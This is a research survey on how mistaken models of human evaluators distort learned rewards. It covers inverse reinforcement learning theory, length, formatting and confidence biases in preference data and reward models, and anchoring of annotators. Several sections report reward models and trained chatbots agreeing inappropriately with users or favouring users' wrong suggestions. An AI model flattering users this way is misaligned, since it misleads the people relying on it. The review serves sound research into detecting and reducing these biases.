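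The negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues show how to construct a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's in every state and under every reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward for this person is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take.

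In a variant of their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ). Low numbers are best when θ is near 0, and high numbers are best when it is near 1. The program sees the person choose 0.99 once and concludes that θ is near 1. But suppose that when θ is near 0, this person is a billion times more likely than the program assumes to pick a number in an interval around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide. The person would still pick a number in that interval only about 6 times in 10,000, so the KL divergence between the person's behavior and the program's model is just 0.01. Yet 0.99 is among this person's most likely choices when θ is near 0, so the program's estimate of θ can be wrong by almost the whole range.

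Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the construction places the quirk exactly on the actions in the dataset. More data would also expose it in this example, since nearly all of the person's other choices would fall outside the sliver and fit a θ near 0.

### A bound on the reward error

The positive result is a bound:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

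The average runs over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change.

With unlimited data, the fitted parameters explain the data at least as well as the true parameters do under the assumed model. No model can explain the data better than the true choice probabilities, so the fitted parameters' advantage over the true parameters is at most the KL divergence. If the average log-probability falls by at least (c/2)d² at a distance d from its peak, then (c/2)d² cannot exceed the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

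Hong and colleagues call the curvature condition strong log-concavity and require it for every action in every state, under both the true and the assumed choice probabilities. The short argument needs it only for the assumed model, averaged over the data, but even this weaker condition can fail or give a very small c.

In a choice between two options with a reward gap g, the curvature at β = 1 is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.0066 at 5. The constant c must be the smallest curvature over the allowed range of gaps. Suppose the true gap is 1 and 10% of labels flip at random. The KL divergence is then 0.005, and the squared error in the inferred gap is 0.05. The bound on that error is 0.10 if the developer knows that the gap lies between −2 and 2, but 1.6 if it could lie anywhere between −5 and 5.

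The condition fails outright when an action becomes less attractive and then more attractive again as a parameter rises. In Hong and colleagues' example on a 3-by-3 grid, going up from the centre is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

It also fails when several rewards produce the same behaviour, because the log-probability is then flat between them and c is zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a single reward fits best. They define the true reward as the one that best fits the dataset under the true choice probabilities, so the bound leaves out the error from having a small sample.

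For myopia, they also bound the KL divergence itself:

The KL divergence is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ assumed − γ true| / ((1 − γ assumed)(1 − γ true)).

With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.90, this bound permits a divergence of 80, about twice what is possible. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the values of two actions can differ by at most 40 at a discount factor of 0.95, so the model gives every action a probability of at least exp(−41.1). The divergence therefore can't exceed about 41, even for someone who always takes the action with the lowest probability under the model. The bound does shrink as the discount factors converge, but they would have to agree to within about 0.00003 to bring it down to 0.1, so it provides no usable guarantee.

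### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested the positive result on three 8-by-4 grids. A simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a riskier route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The program had to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of an unintended move, and others were myopic. The program's model of them included neither error.

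In all three grids, small divergences came with small reward errors. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, underestimating the unintended moves distorted the reward faster than in the other two, but it also raised the divergence faster.

The second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated pilots who misjudged their sideways thrust, or who had not finished learning the game, gave similar results.

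To include human errors, the researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a network to imitate their combined play and serve as the demonstrator. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The program's model of the demonstrator started as a near-optimal pilot. As the researchers mixed in more of the network's behaviour, the divergence and the reward error fell.

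This result is encouraging, but the test favoured the hypothesis. Mixing in the true behaviour moves the model straight towards the truth, so the divergence was bound to fall. A real improvement to a model might fix one error but leave another that the first had been offsetting. The demonstrator was also a single imitation of ten people rather than ten people with different habits. Each task had only one unknown number, which left little room for very different rewards to produce the same behaviour.

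### Which errors Boltzmann-based inference tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which demonstrators a program can model wrongly and still learn an acceptable reward. The answer depends on what counts as acceptable. They assume unlimited data on behaviour in every state and allow the reward to take any form.

If the learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one, the Boltzmann model can be very wrong about the demonstrator and still work. It works whenever the best action in each state is also the one the demonstrator is most likely to choose, provided every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but a person picks A 50% of the time, C 30% and B 20%. The program wrongly ranks C above B, but it still puts A first. The length bias of 0.6 from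 the earlier example fails this test because it makes evaluators pick the worse answer more often than not, but a bias of 0.3 passes.

A β that varies from state to state also passes. In the earlier example of mathematics and cooking, it caused a misranking only for a kind of pair that evaluators had never compared, whereas Skalse and Abate assume data on every state.

If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. A program that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error by either standard. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about their objective, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as that mistaken objective would.

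Neither standard tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions do. Skalse and Abate expected nearly correct values to give similar policies, but they did not analyse this. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, did, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It measures the distance between rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. With any error in the discount factor, however small, the program cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

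A small example shows why. Suppose a person's long-run preferences have a discount factor of 0.95, but the person plans with 0.9. They can take a payoff of 1 now or choose an alternative that plays out over two steps. Here are two possible versions of the alternative:

| Alternative | Value at 0.9, used in planning | Value at 0.95, the long-run preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 now, then 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
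| 18 now, then −18 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The person chooses both versions equally often. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will infer a value of 1.8 for both. That is nearly right for the first but wrong for the second, where the person would do better in the long run by taking the payoff of 1.

If the person planned with a discount factor of 0.949 instead, the same reversal would require a gain of about 760 followed by a loss of about 800. A very small error in the discount factor can therefore ruin the inference, but only if the reward contains huge gains and losses that nearly cancel.

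A wrong model of what actions do causes a similar problem. Suppose a person wrongly believes the ground is icy, so that a move to the right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on ice, so the person moves right equally often under either. But on dry ground, where moves go straight, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalizes it.

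The follow-up also proves that a slight change in behaviour can correspond to the opposite reward. If A is better than B by 0.01 and β = 1, a person picks A 50.25% of the time. If that rate falls by half a percentage point, the inferred order reverses. Considering only large rewards doesn't solve this, because a large reward can consist mostly of amounts that cancel out.

These are worst-case results, and limiting the rewards under consideration can remove the worst cases, as long as the true reward is not excluded. For example, if only one move in the task earns a reward, an error in the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Without any limit, worst-case reasoning may give no basis for choosing between policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which every policy has an infinitely bad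 worst case.

### When the right model is not enough

Even a perfect model of the evaluator may leave the reward undetermined. Skalse and Abate show this for hyperbolic discounting, using a gym membership as an example. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 and the later benefit gives 30. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

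Faced with this conflict, the naive discounters described earlier would join and then go home, the sophisticated ones would never join, and a resolute person would join and exercise anyway. A program has to know which type of person it is observing and how steeply that person discounts.

Skalse and Abate prove that even this knowledge, with unlimited data, generally isn't enough to find the best policy under exponential discounting. In a two-step task, suppose the reward changes so that the first move earns 10 more and every possible second move earns 20 less. When choosing the first move, the person counts the later loss at half its size, so the two changes cancel. At the second step, every option is worse by the same amount, so that choice doesn't change either. The person therefore behaves exactly as before, but under exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9, the two changes together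 are worth 10 − 18 = −8.

This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that a known bias can make behaviour more informative. Their program chose from only 64 candidate rewards, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward.

### Telling an anchor from a taste

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program that knows nothing about how a person plans. Any behaviour then fits any reward, as explained in the discussion of learned planners. They add that for any policy a robot follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives the robot at least half the maximum possible regret. Observing the person in more tasks does not necessarily help.

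One might hope to solve this by preferring the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one that the shortest computer program can produce. But three useless explanations are about as short as any:

- The person has no preferences and follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails every time.

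Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and each of these explanations adds very little beyond that. A realistic explanation has to add more, such as how strongly anchors affect each person and why they affect the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a realistic explanation from one in which the person has the opposite preferences and acts against them.

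The argument that the useless explanations are short is close to a proof, although it depends on the choice of programming language. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds about it.

Suppose one person offers £1 for a chocolate bar after seeing a low number and £3 after seeing a high one. Another offers £1 for a plain bar and £3 for one with nuts. Both follow the formula price = 1 + 2d, where d is 1 for the high number or the nuts and 0 otherwise. Most people would call the first effect a bias and the second a taste, but the formula doesn't distinguish them. An experiment that assigned numbers or nuts at random could show whether each changes the price, but not whether it should.

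In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong adds a case in between, where people pay less for the same chocolate from a rude seller. Some would call this a bias, and others would say it is fair to care about manners. A preference for longer chatbot answers may be similar, because some extra length is useful detail and some is padding. A developer who treats the whole preference as bias would also distort the reward.

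Behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish bias from preference, so a developer also has to make an assumption. Armstrong suggests drawing on the models that people use to understand themselves and each other, since these models largely agree on the clear cases. A developer could apply this by ruling that certain details, such as an irrelevant number, must not affect the reward.

Other assumptions concern how people plan or learn. Shah and colleagues, for example, assume that people are close to optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed, and assumes instead that the person is still learning.

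### Why the findings disagree

The pessimistic and optimistic findings seem to concern mostly different questions. This is an inference from the results, and none of the papers establishes it.

The theorems are consistent with each other. Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on different rewards that produce the same behaviour, and Hong and colleagues' bound does not apply there because c is zero. Hong and colleagues' experiments, which each had one unknown number, were also unlikely to produce such cases. How much a given error matters therefore depends on which rewards the program allows.

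The size of the mismatch matters too. When Hong and colleagues gradually increased a bias from zero, the reward error grew with the mismatch. Chan and colleagues included biases strong enough to change which action a person usually takes, such as a planning horizon too short to reach the best reward. Under such a bias, the Boltzmann model fails even Skalse and Abate's more lenient standard.

Chan and colleagues' fixed β of 10 also makes a mismatch look worse. Suppose the true reward gap between two options is 1 and a person picks the worse option 10% of the time. The KL divergence of the person's choices from the assumed model is 0.67 at β = 10, 0.09 at β = 1 and zero at the best-fitting β of 2.2.

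Finally, the researchers measured different things. In this table, the program assumes β = 1 and a developer always uses the answer with the higher learned reward. A positive learned gap means that the better answer ranks first:

| Evaluators | True gap | Learned gap | KL divergence | Squared error | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable than assumed (β = 2) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0 |
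| 20% of labels flipped | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bias of 0.6 towards the better answer | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.037 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Bias of 0.6 towards the worse answer | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Bias of 0.1 towards the worse answer | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The two biases of 0.6 have the same squared error, but only one lowers the true reward. The bias in the last row has the smallest divergence and squared error, yet it reverses the ranking. It would completely fail a ranking test, although it lowers the true reward by only 0.05.

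An evaluator model's close overall fit is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning a good reward. The most dangerous errors make people usually choose the worse option when the true difference is large, or make it impossible to tell from the data which of several rewards is right when those rewards call for very different behaviour.

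## Length, style and agreement in judgments of text

An evaluator model can fit the data closely and still miss a bias, so researchers also test for particular biases. In judgments of text, they have mostly studied length, formatting, confident wording and agreement with the user. The size and even the direction of a bias can differ between the people who compare the answers, the reward model fitted to their choices, and the language model that developers train with that reward model. Most studies measure the bias in only one or two of the three.

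### Early evidence on length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the role of length throughout the procedure. It used human comparisons of answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). In all three datasets, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more than half the time. The reward models relied on length much more heavily. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

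Reinforcement learning then lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into 20-token bins and compared rewards within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the learned reward with a score for coming close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a model trained on the learned reward. The other two datasets gave similar results. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, so they may have favoured length themselves. But length alone does not explain the wins, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even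 though it gave longer texts than training on the length score did (141 tokens against 118).

So a slight preference in the labels led to a strong one in the reward model and a large change in the trained model. But the reward models were weak by current standards. The one for WebGPT predicted only 61.5% of held-out labels.

### Is a preference for length a bias?

More recent data also show people choosing longer answers. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, found that in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of answers, the longer answer won about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Chosen answers were only slightly longer in the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), averaging 956 characters against 940 for rejected ones. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning answers to clinical questions are systematically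 longer. It interprets this as verbosity bias, because people often preferred longer answers that were no better on safety-critical criteria.

The main objection to this interpretation is that longer answers often contain more useful information. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of language-model judges, which found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If the same is true of people, a correlation between length and preference may reflect good judgment.

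Ferrara and colleagues prove that knowing who gave each label reveals how annotators differ in their preference for length, but not how much of the preference they share is bias. Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot settle this, so researchers deliberately change the length of an answer and ask people to judge it again.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality (intermediate, good and excellent). The attorneys preferred the document meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so it was unclear whether the attorneys had responded to quality or length.

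The researchers then kept each excellent document and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the new version was 1,400 words. Twelve of the original attorneys judged 300 such pairs. The excellent document won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and 43.7% afterwards.

A simple calculation divides the original advantage in two. Suppose length adds L to the excellent document's win rate when it is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q both times:

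0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L.

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. The 95% confidence interval for L is wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points. Yang and colleagues caution that L is not a measure of bias, because a model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add useful analysis, and the attorneys may have preferred the longer answers for that reason.

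A better test would vary length and content separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this for language models used as judges. In 50 pairs of answers, one is a padded version of the other, with more elaboration but no new facts. In another 25, one answer is complete and the other is the same text cut to about 40% of its length. A judge who cares only about length would pick the longer text in both cases, while one who cares about content would pick the complete answer over the cut one but have no reason to prefer the padded one. The same design would work with people, provided the padding adds no content, which researchers can check. In its experiments on image descriptions, *When More Words Say Less* (2026) asked people how specific the descriptions were as well as which ones they preferred.

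Even a perfect experiment of this kind can't settle whether a preference is a bias, because that depends on a value judgment about what should count, as in Armstrong's example of the rude chocolate seller. If people like a second explanation that contains no new facts, it may have helped them understand the first one.

### "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people with reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

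The researchers used a language model to build each pair. The model first rewrote an ordinary answer to have more of the feature, for example to be longer, and was told to keep everything else the same if possible. Any rewrite may also change the wording in other ways, so comparing this version with the original would be unfair. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the new version to reduce the feature, and compared the two rewrites.

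Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Judging vagueness needed expertise, so three of the paper's authors did it. The researchers then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset.

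The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. People mostly rejected padding when they saw it next to a shorter version, which suggests that much of the preference for length in ordinary data is a preference for content.

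The rewrites are imperfect, however. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol. The longer sentence has more information but is much clumsier, so people may have rejected it for its style rather than its length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a reward model disagreed with the human majority. It averaged 39.4% across features and models, but was about 15% for structure and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. This measure is useful because it can reveal errors that overall rates hide. The reward models chose the more sycophantic answer at roughly the same rate as people, slightly less often, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs because they often chose it where people did not.

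Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three people chose the same answer in only about one in six of the length pairs that had a clear majority. The 33.7% is based on about 90 such pairs, which gives it a standard error of 5 points, too small to explain the difference from 60.1%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples of the Skywork training data to find the source of the biases. When only one of two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. They conclude that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data.

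This conclusion needs some care because a reward model counts as preferring an answer whenever it scores that answer higher, however small the difference. If people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time in every pair, a perfectly fitted reward model would score it higher in all of them. That could make a mild preference look extreme, but it cannot explain the result for length, where people and reward models had opposite preferences. The training labels do not explain that result well either, because they correlated with length about as strongly as people's choices did on the rewritten pairs. Further training on pairs in which the biased answer loses reduced the reward models' preference for all five features, which shows that data can change the biases but not that the original data caused them.

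### Reward models that penalise length

Some newer reward models have the opposite length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer and still be correct. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the original correct answer to the wrong one as often as it prefers the wordier version to the wrong one.

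An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, was no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was the wordy one, because the model rewarded length. Several newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was wordy, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

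A positive correlation between a model's scores and length does not establish that the model favours longer text. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these newer models, penalised added words in the mathematics experiment, yet its scores on the varied answers of RewardBench 2, a standard test, had a correlation of +0.27 with length. This would make sense if the longer answers in RewardBench 2 tend to be better.

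Other measurements with current reward models also show weaker links with length than Singhal and colleagues found. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and chosen answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones.

Researchers can also test reward models on real answers instead of rewrites. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test set of pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the user preferred the shorter answer, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. This avoids artificial text, but choosing pairs by their labels creates a different problem. If 60% of users would prefer the longer answer in a pair, that pair enters the test only when one of the other 40% judged it. A reward model that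 agrees with most users is then marked wrong. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of bias unless several people have judged each pair.

### Formatting

In some datasets, people strongly prefer formatted answers, even after accounting for length. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a program to find the main ways paired answers differ, then estimated how each difference changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays constant. They left out mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers. In data from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. Movva and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and better chatbots may simply use more formatting. But people also favoured structure in the rewriting experiment,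 where the content was meant to stay the same, so the preference is probably real. It can also be reasonable, because a list can make an answer easier to read.

Two equally strong preferences in the labels can have different effects on the trained model. In MultiPref, long answers and formatted answers each won about 73% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues trained two language models on these labels with direct preference optimization. The average answer, initially about 300 tokens long, grew by 96 tokens in the smaller model and 68 in the larger one. The share of answers with formatting rose only from 58% to 62% in the smaller model and from 56% to 57% in the larger one, which is within the variation between training runs.

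The models had still learned some of the preference for formatting. The reward implied by their training predicted annotators' choices about 7 percentage points better when the answers differed in formatting than when they did not. The formatting of the models' own answers would not have revealed this.

Reward models can also respond to less visible aspects of style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each text was of a particular language model's writing, compared with other models. This measure correlated weakly with the scores from all five reward models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some language models. Rewards used to train one of those language models may therefore partly reflect how typical a text is of that model's style.

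### Confidence and hedging

Evaluators who give little weight to errors may prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for answers with their ratings of specific errors. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the overall scores much less than other kinds of error did. The researchers suspect that people's first impressions of an answer influence how they judge its individual errors.

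Later data show no general preference for confidence. Movva and colleagues estimated these changes in win rate, again with length held constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
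| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 point (not significant) |

The features differ across datasets, and the HH-RLHF feature combines honest uncertainty with evasion. Preferences also seem to depend on the setting. Reddit users who ask for advice may want a clear answer, while PRISM participants were asked to discuss values and controversial subjects.

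*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) isolates the effect of hedging in a controlled experiment. When researchers added hedges only to an AI system's wrong statements, people accepted 34% of those statements instead of 59%, and their estimates of how likely the statements were to be correct fell by 17 points. People were right to trust these statements less, but discounting correct statements just as heavily would be a bias. In another condition, the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, hedging 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of correct statements fell by 18 points overall, but this could be chance (p = 0.09).

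The evidence for reward models is clearer. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is". In their view, a reward model should rank confident correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and confident wrong answers last. All five reward models scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

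This preference for confidence doesn't always reach the trained model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models, and the Llama model's expressed confidence did not change. When they added a penalty for long answers, its answers became shorter, but it also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. A test of the reward model alone would not have predicted when its preference for confidence would affect the trained model.

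### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found early evidence that people reward agreement. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred when truthfulness and other qualities were held constant.

Agreement is often appropriate, however, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, a version of the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it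 was more agreeable:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, compared with 73% for long answers in MultiPref. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest figure in the table is for invalid moral claims.

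Even that figure may not be due to agreement alone, because the answers in these ordinary pairs can differ in many ways. An answer that challenges the user may also refuse to help, and Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowered an answer's win rate in the same source by 31 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues used controlled pairs, in which one answer was rewritten to validate the user's opinion, and people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time. Language models used as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, so replacing human evaluators with them may introduce a bias that people don't have. This experiment tested mild validation of opinions, though, and people may react differently when an answer endorses a factual mistake.

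Reward models sometimes prefer factual mistakes that a user has suggested. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. The DeBERTa model preferred wrong suggestions 63% of the time and correct ones only 60%, so it was unreliable even when the user was right. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of sycophancy, because it preferred correct suggestions 99.6% of the time but also preferred wrong ones 58% of the time.

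The final model's agreement can also come from sources other than human evaluators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a language model as the judge, using instructions that emphasized values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. The trained model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down the same values. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training. Developers therefore can't assume that a sycophantic chatbot's evaluators preferred flattery.

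## Anchors, presentation order and the set of options

An evaluator's judgment can also depend on things outside the answer, such as a number already on the screen, the answer's position, or the answers shown with it. Developers control most of these, so they can often randomize them and turn a bias into noise, as in the earlier example of evaluators who favour the answer on the left.

### Anchoring as unfinished adjustment

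Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in a group that saw 10 and 45% in a group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the number (the anchor), adjust it towards a more plausible value, and stop too soon. People can also supply their own anchor. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from the result.

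In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) argue that it can be sensible to stop adjusting away from an anchor early, because thinking takes time and each further adjustment improves the estimate less. Suppose someone starts 6 points from the right value, and each round of thought removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The first round moves the estimate by 1.2 points, the fifth by 0.5 and the tenth by 0.16. After five rounds, about a third of the original distance remains.

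Earlier experiments they review fit this account. Time pressure, distraction and alcohol make people adjust less away from an anchor. Anchoring is stronger when people are unsure of the quantity, and expertise seems to weaken it. Paying people for accuracy usually helps when they produce the anchor themselves, but when someone else supplies it, payment may help only if they know which way to adjust. Hurried evaluators are therefore likely to rely most on an anchor when a prompt is hard.

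### Random anchors and informative ones

A simple model treats a rating as a weighted mean:

rating = (1 − w) × true value + w × anchor.

The wheel-of-fortune medians imply that w is 0.36 and that the estimate without an anchor is 34%. In the earlier example of an evaluator who rates an answer 8 after seeing a 9 and 6 after seeing a 3, w is one third and the true value is 7.5. The formula is only approximate. Lieder and colleagues cite evidence that making an already absurd anchor more extreme has less effect than the formula predicts.

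A random anchor shrinks the differences between answers and adds noise. With an anchor weight of w = 1/3, two answers whose true values differ by 3 get ratings that differ by 2 on average. If each rating has its own random anchor from 1 to 10, the worse answer gets the higher rating 6% of the time and ties 4% of the time. Averaging more ratings of each answer makes both outcomes less likely.

They don't fix an anchor that depends on the answer, such as a rating suggested by a language model. Suppose X is worth 8 and Y is worth 6, but the model suggests 4 for X and 9 for Y. If evaluators move a third of the way toward the suggestions, the average ratings will be 6.7 and 7.0, so the learned reward will rank Y first. If the model adds 3 points for length, the same evaluators will add 1 point for length, even if they have no length bias themselves.

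A suggestion can still improve each rating. Suppose an evaluator's own error and the model's error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 2. With w = 1/3, the error of a single rating falls from 2 to 1.5. But every evaluator who rates that answer sees the same suggestion, so averaging does not remove the model's error. With 100 evaluators, the error of the average is 0.2 without suggestions and 0.7 with them. In this example, the suggestion makes the average more accurate if fewer than five people rate each answer, and less accurate if more than five do.

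### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers on the effect of suggested labels. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and marked which of 20 labels applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, one as a plain list, one as a list that disclosed its AI origin, and one as highlighted options on the form.

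| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

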